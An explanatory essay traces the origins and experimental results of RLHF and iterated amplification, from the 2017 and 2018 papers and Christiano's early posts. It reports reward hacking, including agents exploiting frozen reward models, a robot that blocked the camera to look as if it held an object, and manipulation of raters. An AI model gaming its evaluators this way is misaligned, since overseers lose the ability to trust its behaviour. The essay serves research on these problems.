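# Why RLHF was adopted and iterated amplification was not

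## The two methods and the people behind them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and iterated amplification are two methods of training AI systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In RLHF, people compare pairs of the system's outputs, a second network learns to predict which output they would prefer, and the system then trains to score well with that network. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of the system, the system learns to give those assisted answers on its own, and the cycle repeats with copies of the improved system. Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that RLHF could work with modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018).

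Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on both papers, and both were then at the AI company OpenAI. The methods also belong to one line of thought, since Christiano meant amplification to repair a weakness he expected in training on human judgement. RLHF became a core step in training chat assistants, including those built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, while iterated amplification, at least under that name, stayed in research. Because the methods had so much in common at the start, it is hard to explain the difference by who proposed them or where.

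### Training signals and goals without formulas

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes those values until the network does better at some task. This requires a measure of "better", which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei call the *training signal*, whatever form it takes.

In supervised learning, a network trains on correct answers. It might be shown photographs with the right labels and adjusted until its own labels match. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead. At each step *t*, the system, called an agent, receives an observation *o_t* and takes an action *a_t*, and the environment returns a number *r_t*, the reward. Training shifts the agent's *policy*, its rule for turning observations into actions, towards whatever brings the highest total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for a little less.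 The reward is easy to supply for a board game, where a win can earn one point and a loss none.

A language model is a network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It writes whole passages by predicting repeatedly. A model that predicts text well may still not answer questions well. Given a question, it may continue with five more, because its training text also includes lists of questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of material chosen for a purpose. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the material consists of example answers for the model to imitate. Developers can also use reinforcement learning if someone can supply a reward for good answers. Neither of the two papers fine-tuned a language model. The 2017 experiments used video games and simulated robots, and the 2018 experiments used small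 algorithmic puzzles.

Supplying the reward is the hard part. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it isn't clear what function. A designer can write a rough approximation, but the robot often finds a way to earn the reward without doing what the designer wanted. Even a task that looks easy to specify can turn out badly. *Learning from human preferences*, a post on OpenAI's website by Amodei, Christiano and Ray, gives a hand-written reward for making a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The reward multiplied the speed of backward rotation by one plus small bonuses for height, motor effort and backward movement. The robot did flip, but the three thought its flip much less elegant than the one produced by a person's feedback.

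The omissions can matter more outside robotics. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an early blog post copied on the explanatory website Arbital, Christiano considered a system that buys any asset whose expected price is higher tomorrow than today. This rule doesn't account for assets that turn out to be frozen, or purchases that are illegal or unethical. Nobody can list every such exception beforehand, and there are more of them as the system gets more freedom to act.

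People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither define nor demonstrate, so their judgement can stand in for the missing formula, but only on tasks they are able to assess. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei sorted tasks by the kind of signal available. Winning at Go has an "algorithmic" signal, because a program can check the result, while driving "well" has a "human" one, because a person can watch and judge. They saw no good signal for designing a transit system, setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't take in enough of the situation to judge what an AI system did. One could in principle wait for results, such as economic growth after several years, but the AI system would learn from such feedback very slowly.

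They noted that in practice developers tend to fall back on a short-term measure that correlates with what they want, such as user satisfaction in place of long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises reported satisfaction hard enough may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei listed the 2017 work among early attempts at reinforcement learning from a human signal, and aimed amplification at tasks where that signal is unavailable. A developer choosing between the two methods that year would have been choosing between tools for different jobs. The methods could even be combined, since the three suggested that a person assisted by copies of the model might supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

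### Who wrote the two papers

Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei wrote the 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind (2017) placed Christiano, Amodei and Brown at OpenAI and Leike, Martic and Legg at DeepMind, but the conference version of the paper lists Brown under Google Brain, another Google research group.

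Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei wrote the 2018 paper. Christiano and Amodei, the only people who worked on both papers, were at OpenAI, and a footnote says that Shlegeris did his share of the 2018 work there too, but half of the 2017 authors worked for DeepMind.

Christiano's view of why the methods belonged together is better documented than Amodei's. According to the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, joined OpenAI to work on alignment and eventually ran its language model alignment team. Amodei was his manager there. In his retrospective *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (25 January 2023), Christiano recalls that he had thought of starting with synthetic feedback, in which a program stands in for the human judge, but Amodei persuaded him that going straight to real people would be more compelling.

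Leike co-wrote a research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which also starts by learning a reward function from feedback. Researchers at both laboratories supported training on human judgement.

### The programme that joined them

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano defined *alignment* as building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. His basic plan was to have people evaluate a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train the system towards the actions they rate highly. He saw two problems with this: human evaluation is expensive, and at some point it becomes too hard for the evaluator. Roughly speaking, RLHF addresses the first problem, and amplification is a proposed answer to the second.

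Christiano had written about both methods before either paper existed. He dates his first post on the subject to 2015, and he last edited the index page of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* on 2 February 2016. At the time, he used "AI control" to mean much the same problem as alignment.

*Efficient feedback*, an undated post by Christiano that Arbital copied, addresses the cost problem. The usual way to train a system to answer questions is to have it imitate answers written by people. Christiano objected that this treats every answer unlike the human one as worthless, and that it pushes the system to answer as a person would even where another approach would suit it better. Scoring the system's own answers avoids both faults, but the scores apply only to the system that gave those answers. As the system changes, it needs new scores, so people have to keep judging throughout training. One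 remedy he proposed was to train an "evaluator" alongside the system to predict the human ratings and do most of the judging. He also wondered whether comparisons might work better than absolute scores, because a scale of scores would need constant adjustment as the system improved. The post already outlines much of the 2017 method.

Christiano raised the difficulty problem in the same early writing. In Arbital's copy of *A possible stance for AI control research*, he warned that a method that relies on users to understand and judge an agent's behaviour may work very well now but become unreliable as AI improves. He proposed having the system itself help the judge. In Arbital's copy of *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, a human overseer, Hugh, rates the actions of an agent, Arthur, and may consult Arthur while deciding on the rating. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a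 slightly smarter one, which can oversee the next, and so on.

Kumar (2016) gives a consistent outside account from the same period in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had recommended a $50,000 grant for Christiano's research. In Christiano's example, an amateur chess player cannot judge a strong player's move in a few minutes, but with a few hours she can work through the alternatives and come to a meaningful view of it. Extra time makes up for some missing skill, though presumably not for any amount of it. Once AI systems know far more than their evaluators, he told Kumar, the evaluators will need to "enlist the help of more AI systems". In slides from January of the next year, Christiano (2017) has an expert train a weak agent, has the two work together and think longer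 to find better decisions, and then repeats the process. The slides number these steps and follow them with a section headed "Many problems to solve".

He described to 80,000 Hours what happens without such help. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or they can refuse everything they don't understand and give up a large share of what the AI could do for them. He hoped that the assisted overseer would stay ahead of the system in training, and that the system would remain aligned from one round to the next. If both held, amplification would offer a way out.

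In his 2023 retrospective, Christiano says he worked on RLHF partly to show that the basic approach was feasible and partly to get other people working on its flaws, even though unaided human evaluation was going to fail in the end. Before 2017, he writes, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to, and many in alignment, thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical for "more boring reasons", and they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. Amplification and its relatives also depend on learning from expensive judgements, so he had to solve that problem before he could build them.

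Christiano wrote this retrospective account in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. He was replying to some people concerned with AI safety who argued that RLHF research had done harm by making AI more useful and profitable. He was defending work he had taken part in, so he had reason to remember RLHF as a step towards something safer.

Documents from the time support much of Christiano's account, however. The early posts and the 2016 profile contain both halves of the plan. In *A possible stance for AI control research*, he also recommended the order of work he later claimed to have followed, which was to get methods running on existing systems and then take on harder assumptions one at a time. His account of what other researchers believed has the least support, since it rests on private conversations. Christiano and colleagues did write in 2017 that using human feedback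 directly as a reward would be "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They also cited a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, so other researchers had already been pursuing the idea. The closest of those studies dealt with much simpler problems, such as simulated bodies with four degrees of freedom, and the doubts Christiano met were probably mainly about applying the idea to larger problems.

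OpenAI continued to describe its work in similar terms after the two papers. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), it said that it was improving its AI systems' ability to learn from human feedback and to help humans evaluate AI. The second aim is close to the idea behind amplification, but stating a research aim does not mean that OpenAI was using the method.

### What counts as adoption

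*Adoption* means regular use of a method in training models that a developer releases. Research use does not count, however good the results, nor does inclusion in a company's research plans. The 2017 paper therefore does not count as adoption of RLHF, because its game players and simulated robots were experiments, not products. Names can make adoption hard to identify, since a developer might train released models on answers that a model produced with help from copies of itself and never call the procedure iterated amplification. Whether any developer has done this is a separate question from what happened to the method as originally described.

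Developers may have adopted RLHF rather than amplification for several reasons. RLHF may have produced gains that they could measure early, while amplification had little to show on tasks that anyone cared about. RLHF may also have been easier to build, and amplification may have needed more computing or human labour. Developers may have had a pressing product problem that RLHF solved, but none that called for amplification. The models of the time may have been too weak to help a human overseer. Or the people who cared most about amplification may have been too few, or may have left before they could finish it. These explanations overlap, so evidence for one need not count against the rest. For instance, a weak model would also make amplification achieve less for the computing and labour it used.

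## How learning from human preferences works and what the 2017 paper showed

In the 2017 paper, the policy controls a simulated robot or plays a video game, and the reward model learns at the same time. The policy trains on the reward model's estimates, not directly on the person's judgements, so a few hundred or a few thousand judgements can guide millions of steps of practice.

### Three processes at once

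Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. One was ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reward at each step was the reward model's estimate, written r̂(*o_t*, *a_t*). Because these estimates shift as the reward model learns, the team chose algorithms that work well with a changing reward.

Meanwhile, a program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the policy's *trajectories*, the records of what it observed and did, and sends them in pairs to a human rater. The rater picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says she can't tell. Contractors did most of this work and averaged three to five seconds per pair. The program discards the "can't tell" pairs and stores the rest.

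The remaining process trains the reward model on the stored answers. The policy uses the latest version of the reward model, its behaviour changes, and the new behaviour supplies new clips. No process waits for another to finish. Raters answer questions at the highest rate early on, when the policy is still acting at random, and at a lower rate as training continues.

The contractors' instructions asked them to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and explained what that meant for each task. For example, Cheetah, a running robot, "should move to the right as fast as possible". For the Atari games, contractors also had to play for five minutes before judging any clips. So most of the experiments tested whether comparisons could convey a goal that the researchers had already described to the contractors, which is easier than conveying one that nobody can describe.

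### From choices to rewards

A rater's answer contains no number, but reinforcement learning needs one at every step. Christiano and colleagues got from one to the other by assuming something about how people choose. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip and call the totals R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is then

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

where ≻ means "is preferred to". This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Only the difference between the totals matters. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the estimated chance that one beats the other.

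Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. The formula then gives a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73, that the rater will choose clip 1.

Training then changes the reward model to make the raters' actual answers more probable. It does this by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, a sum over all the stored pairs:

loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ(1) log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ(2) log P(2 ≻ 1)]

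Here μ records the rater's answer: if she chose clip 1, μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0, and for a tie both are one half. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if she chose clip 1 and 1.31 if she chose clip 2. An answer therefore changes the reward model more when the model gave it a low probability.

People sometimes press the wrong key, however, even when one clip is obviously better. The formula doesn't account for this, because its predicted chance of a "wrong" answer shrinks towards zero as the totals move apart. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. A direct follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), writes the corrected probability as 0.9P + 0.05, which turns the 0.73 of the example into 0.71. The correction matters much more when the totals are far apart. If they differ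 by 10, one mistaken answer adds about 10 to the loss under the plain formula and about 3 under the corrected one, so a few mistakes can't distort the whole reward model.

Comparisons also don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so the system rescales the predicted rewards to a standard average and spread. They don't directly show how much better one clip is than another, either. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 and to one worth 100, and the label is the same both times. The reward model can learn that 100 is far better only if other comparisons happen to include clips with values in between.

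The assumption that people judge a clip by its summed reward is more open to doubt. A player who blunders where points are plentiful may still score more in two seconds than one who plays well where they are scarce, but a human rater may prefer the better play. One of the paper's anonymous reviewers suspected something of this kind, according to the reports later published by NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted it. Knox and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 and, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), found that people's choices follow differences in *regret* more closely than differences in summed reward. Regret is, roughly, how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available.

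In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people to judge clips of a delivery task by either regret or summed reward. Reward functions learned from the people trained on regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from a control group, while training people on summed reward gave comparatively poor results. But the experiment used only one simple task, and the 2017 instructions probably brought contractors' answers closer to the formula by telling them to ignore how the agent got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip. Even so, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses the 2017 reward model as the standard architecture for this kind of learning.

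### Robots and games with a hidden score

Christiano and colleagues mostly tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent during training and used afterward to grade the result. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also stopped telling the agent when an episode ended, because ending an episode whenever a robot falls over would reveal that falling is bad.

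"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compares three ways of training. In the first, people compared the clips. In the second, a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward, and the paper calls these labels synthetic. The third, the baseline, was ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, whose performance the team hoped to approach but didn't expect to beat.

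The eight simulated robotics tasks included running, swimming, reaching for a point and balancing a pendulum. With 700 labels per task, the method came close to the baseline on all eight. Human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they did clearly better. The team had asked raters to prefer clips in which Ant was standing upright, which turned out to help the robot learn to move.

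With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward, and so guides the policy earlier. One NIPS reviewer did not accept this, and argued that the synthetic labels contain nothing that isn't in the true reward, so the result was "highly unexpected" and needed a more rigorous analysis.

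The seven Atari games were harder, and the team collected 5,500 human labels for each. With synthetic labels, the method matched or came near the baseline on BeamRider and Pong, and did so more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. It never matched the baseline on Space Invaders and Breakout, but the agent did improve, often clearing the first level of Space Invaders. Human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels.

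Qbert was the clearest failure. With human labels, the agent never learned to clear the first level. Ibarz and colleagues put the 2017 score at roughly 13,000 with 5,500 synthetic labels from the program, so the policy could evidently learn Qbert when the labels were good. Christiano and colleagues thought short clips of the game might be confusing to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. For Breakout, that is harsher than the paper, which reports scores of 20, or 50 with enough labels, using synthetic labels.

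In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human feedback beat the baseline algorithm, which learned from the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so the baseline learned little. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

Each of these human results comes from a single training run, while the synthetic and baseline curves average five runs for the robots and three for the games. Results from this kind of reinforcement learning can vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random starting values. The programmer Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the system as a side project and described the work in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). When he repeated a successful run with the same settings, it worked in one of three attempts, even though the task was his simplest, moving a dot to the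 centre of a square. For lack of time, one of the researchers labelled the clips for two of the eight robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah.

Success on most of fifteen tasks is unlikely to be luck, so the general result looks reliable. More detailed comparisons are much less reliable, such as human labels beating synthetic ones on Ant, or the size of the gap on any one game.

Later evidence is mixed on whether feedback from human raters works better than the true reward. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human labels beat synthetic ones only on BeamRider. In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

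The synthetic labels may also make the method look better than it would with human raters, because the program that produces them never makes mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, tested an updated version of the 2017 method over ten runs per setting, using simulated raters with various human failings, including one that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Performance often dropped when labels could be wrong. Ibarz and colleagues found mistake rates of 5 to 10% among their human raters, but these mistakes did serious damage in only one of their nine games, Montezuma's Revenge. How much errors matter seems to depend heavily on the task.

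### The backflip

All of those tasks already had a formula for success, so the experiments could show only that human comparisons were a workable substitute for it. The method was meant for tasks without such a formula, and Christiano and colleagues tried three: teaching the one-legged robot Hopper to do a backflip, teaching Cheetah to run on one leg, and teaching a car in Enduro to drive level with the other cars instead of overtaking them.

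Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to flip, land upright and repeat after a person compared about 900 pairs of clips, which took less than an hour. Amodei and colleagues report that the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Each clip lasted a second and a half, so the 900 pairs contained about 45 minutes of footage, roughly a hundredth of that experience. Cheetah needed 800 comparisons. The Enduro agent needed about 1,300 and kept almost exactly level with other cars for much of the time, although changes in the background confused it.

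The backflip mattered because the simulator had no reward for one. Amodei and colleagues spent two hours writing their own reward formula, longer than the rating took, and it produced a clumsier flip.

The demonstration has weaknesses as evidence. The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves, and they knew how the algorithm worked and what feedback would help it. There was also no true reward to score the behaviours against, so people have to judge the results from videos. The demonstration does show that an agent can learn such behaviours from human feedback, and at least one of the three has worked for someone else. Rahtz's published code includes an agent that learned from human comparisons to stay alongside the other cars in Enduro.

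### When the labels stop early

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time, a procedure called *ablation*. The most revealing test used synthetic labels, all gathered at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

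This happens because early clips show unskilled play, and a reward model trained only on those clips can learn just part of what makes play good, such as not missing the ball. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no rater has judged, where the reward model's estimates may be wrong. Training pushes the policy towards whatever earns the highest estimate, so it tends to end up exploiting estimates that are too high. When raters keep labelling new clips throughout training, they see the odd behaviour and mark it down, and their labels correct the reward model.

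Ibarz and colleagues tested this more severely by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the reward model was still learning, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model. The researchers saw lasting exploitation of this kind only when the feedback had stopped.

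McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a similar problem in a simulated running robot. The longer the original agent practised between rounds of labelling, the better it became, but the worse its reward model was at training a new agent. They suspect that the labelled clips had come to show mostly good running, so the reward model gave little useful guidance to an agent that couldn't run yet. They used synthetic labels and a very simple true reward, and they note that failures in harder tasks may have other causes. Still, both studies suggest that the 2017 method is better at producing a trained policy than a description of the task that someone else could reuse. A developer training a new agent can't rely on the old reward model and may need to pay for more labels.

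Fresh labels don't help when the rater is fooled. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Raters approved, and more of their answers would have taught the robot to do this more often. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the image to help raters judge depth, which was possible because somebody had noticed what was wrong. Christiano's proposal to give the overseer help from AI was aimed at cases in which nobody would spot the problem and know how to fix it.

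Other ablations tested smaller design choices. Predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting numerical scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better in the Atari games. The reward model learned more per answer from clips than from single frames, and raters needed a moment to understand the scene in either case. The team also trained several reward models and asked raters about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random, and Ibarz and colleagues dropped it because it brought no improvement and slowed the updates.

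### A larger version of an older idea

Before 2017, researchers had already used people's preferences to train policies directly and to infer reward functions. In their 2019 survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues treat the 2017 paper as an extension of those methods to deep reinforcement learning, meaning reinforcement learning with large neural networks. Christiano and colleagues, who wrote the 2017 paper, described it in much the same way. They followed the basic approach of two papers by Akrour and co-authors from 2012 and 2014, and based their method of asking for comparisons largely on Wilson and co-authors (2012).

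The 2017 team worked on larger problems than the earlier groups had. Akrour's group had worked with four degrees of freedom and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features chosen by a programmer. The 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari agents learned from the screen image with no hand-picked features. Wilson's group had tested its method on simulated answers, not on people. Akrour's group had asked about whole trajectories, and switching to short clips let the 2017 team gather about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human effort.

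One of the three NIPS reviewers called the method a trivial extension of earlier work, and another found the paper's contribution "rather incremental". The third recommended acceptance and predicted that the paper would "get a lot of attention from the community".

The criticism seems fair as a judgement of the idea's originality, but the paper did show something new about expense, which had been the obstacle. In an Atari run, 5,500 pairs of clips cover at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or just over 0.5 per cent, and the team estimated that the computing already cost about as much as the raters. A laboratory could now take an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, replace its reward with one learned from a few hours of ordinary people's choices, and expect it to learn something on most tasks. Researchers later applied this approach to language models.

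## How iterated amplification works and what the 2018 paper showed

Christiano intended iterated amplification for tasks on which a person working alone can't judge the model's output. In the 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues use H for this person, a human expert, and X for the model in training. In earlier posts, Christiano called someone in this role the *overseer*. H and several copies of X work on a question together as a composite system, Amplify^H(X), or the *amplified overseer* for short. X learns from the amplified overseer as it would ordinarily learn from H alone.

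The general scheme doesn't specify what X does, how H uses the copies or how X learns. In the paper, X answers questions. H thinks of a useful subquestion and a copy of X answers it. After repeating this a fixed number of times, H answers the original question using the replies. Supervised learning then trains X to give in one step the answer that H reached in several.

Training takes far more of these answers than a person could produce, so the team trained a second network, H', to imitate H. Given a question and the replies so far, H' predicts what H would ask next or, at the end, what H would answer. H' stands in for the person, as the reward model does in RLHF, but it predicts the steps the person would take to reach an answer rather than their judgment of finished output.

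### The training loop

Four processes run in parallel:

1. The system draws a question at random and H answers it with the help of X. The system records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. H' trains on these records to predict H's decisions.
3. The system draws many more questions, and H' answers them with the help of X. The system stores each question with its answer.
4. X trains on the stored pairs.

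H has to keep providing examples throughout training because X's replies change as it improves. H' then receives replies unlike any in the earlier examples, so it has to be trained on new examples of what H would do with them. The 2017 reward model had a similar problem when labeling stopped early.

At first X answers at random, so it can't help H. H can still answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X for easy subquestions and so answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer as well. As this repeats, the amplified overseer (H with X's help) stays slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps improving by learning from its answers.

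Nothing outside this loop scores X's answers. X can still improve because it trains on answers that are better than those it would give unaided. With two or three correct subanswers, H can often give a correct answer that X could not have given directly. H also sets the standard for a good answer by choosing the subquestions and deciding how much weight to give each reply. This makes the method attractive for goals that nobody can write down, but it also means that if H combines the replies badly, X learns the bad combination and no score will show the error.

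Once trained, X can answer a question without working through subquestions. Each training example involves only one round of splitting, and X can reach the answer by other routes, including shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues thought this flexibility important because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it whole. If everything goes well, they write, X ends up approximating "an exponentially large team of copies of H". The distillation half of the method compresses that team into a single fast model.

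### One question, followed down

The simplest task in the paper uses a permutation, a rule σ that sends each element of a set to an element of the same set, with no two going to the same place. The task is to find where an element x ends up after k applications of σ, written σ^k(x). For example, suppose σ acts on eight elements and sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 8 and 8 back to 1. One problem would be to find where 1 ends up after thirteen applications.

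H can look up a single application of σ directly and always gets the right answer. The paper calls such a lookup a *primitive question*. For higher powers, H follows two rules:

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Thirteen is twice six plus one, so H first asks X for the sixth power of σ at 1, and X returns 6. H then asks for the sixth power at 6, and X returns 2. Finally, H looks up where σ sends 2 and finds the answer, 4. The question and answer go into the training data for X.

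X had learned the sixth powers in the same way. Six is twice three, so at an earlier stage H had asked for the third power at 1, which is 7, and then for the third power at 7, which is 6. H doesn't need X for third powers, because three lookups are enough (1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7).

Working out the thirteenth power in full by hand takes thirteen lookups, and each further level of splitting roughly doubles that number. In training, H splits the question only once and leaves the rest to X.

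X therefore learns the powers in order, first 2 and 3, then 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and finally 32 to 63. The paper's accuracy curves for this task show X always slightly behind the amplified overseer it is imitating. The amplified overseer does slightly worse at each level than X does at the level below, because it needs several correct replies from X to get one answer right. If X gets sixth powers right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, both of the replies needed for a thirteenth power will be right about 90% of the time, and the overseer's accuracy on the thirteenth power can't be much higher than that. So X has to become very accurate at one level before it can learn the next.

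X also has to practise on the subquestions that harder questions depend on. If training had included only high powers, X would never have learned the third and sixth powers needed to compute them. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose the mix of questions so that every subquestion was itself reasonably likely to come up.

Another task, finding the shortest path between two points in a network, doesn't break down as neatly as splitting a power in half. One question in this task is which point comes first on the route from x to y. H asks X this question and gets a suggestion, then takes a second suggestion at random, either from X again or from among the neighbours of x. If only one of the two is next to x, H returns that one. If both are, H asks X for their distances to y and returns the closer one. Now and then a random neighbour is better than X's suggestion, and X learns the better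 choice. H is mostly comparing two guesses here rather than breaking the question into easier ones, which is probably closer to how a person would use an assistant on a messy problem.

### Five puzzles with known answers

Each of the five tasks involved a body of facts too large to take in at a glance and questions about it that someone could answer by combining small steps.

| Task | Question | What H does |
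|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x land after k applications of σ? | Asks for the half power twice, and applies σ once more if k is odd |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Looks up the definition, asks for y and z, looks up f |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Puts 0 and then 1 in the first gap, asks for both sums, adds them |
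| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Asks for the first point on the way, asks for the distance from there, adds 1 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Asks for a point on the way to the labelled one, asks for the label there |

In every case, H was a short program the team wrote for the task, and no human took part. When the subanswers contradicted one another or were not enough to determine an answer, the program returned a question mark.

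Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with supervised learning on the true answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown" in training steps, though it used about twice as much computation per question. They had not expected it to beat supervised learning. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the aim was to match supervised learning while using less information. Both methods started with problems of size 8 and worked up to size 64, so the gradual increase in difficulty didn't favour amplification.

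Nearly matching a method trained on the right answers is impressive because X was training on targets that its own earlier versions had helped to produce. Small errors could have compounded until the answers drifted from the truth, but on these tasks they didn't. To steady the process, the team used an average of recent versions of X, rather than the latest one, to answer the subquestions.

The puzzles were also well suited to the method. The lookups at the bottom were always correct and the rules for splitting were sound, so nearly all the errors had to come from the two networks. A human overseer would be a third source of error.

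The first simplification that Christiano and colleagues list is the absence of a human. They say the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a network could learn to imitate the messy way people would do it. The tasks also had answers that a program could compute, which made the experiments easy to run and grade, but amplification is meant for tasks where no such program exists. X learned only by imitation, although Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward instead. Finally, the ready-made mix of questions would not be available in practice. A designer who cared about transit policy, for example, would have to work out which subquestions might arise and train X on them.

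OpenAI described the idea as being in its "very early stages." It said it had not yet used an actual human in its experiments because doing so would introduce complications, but that it planned to. The 2017 RLHF paper had used human raters from the start, so by the end of 2018 only RLHF had evidence from people.

### AlphaZero and the missing score

Much of the reason to expect the loop to work came from board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) described a method called *expert iteration* and tested it on the game Hex. A slow search, guided by a network, looks ahead and picks a move. The network then learns to predict the search's choice, and the improved network makes the next search better.

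DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero worked in much the same way. Christiano's 2017 blog post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes its parts. One function, p, predicted which move the program would eventually choose, and another, v, predicted who would win. The program chose each move by running 1,600 steps of search guided by both functions, and p was then trained to predict that move without the search. Christiano pointed out that p corresponds to the model and the search to amplification. Replacing the search with a person who breaks up questions gives something close to the 2018 method.

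AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, gives some idea of how much a network can learn in this way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish. But AlphaZero was the stronger player, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, it learned entirely by playing against itself. The trained network evidently did work that Stockfish had to do by brute search.

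But a game of Go ends with a winner even if both sides play at random, and the result corrects v, however wrong the program's estimate of its position was. Christiano and colleagues name the lack of such an external objective as the key difference between their method and expert iteration. When a commenter raised the point under the copy of Christiano's post on the forum LessWrong, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said that this was part of the motivation for the experiments. This helps explain the choice of the five puzzles, which tested whether the loop would stay stable without an external objective. On these small, exact problems, it did.

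Another advantage of AlphaZero's search is that it needs only the rules of the game, and one design worked for chess, shogi and Go. Amplification needs someone who knows how to break down each problem, and in the 2018 experiments the researchers wrote a new H for each task.

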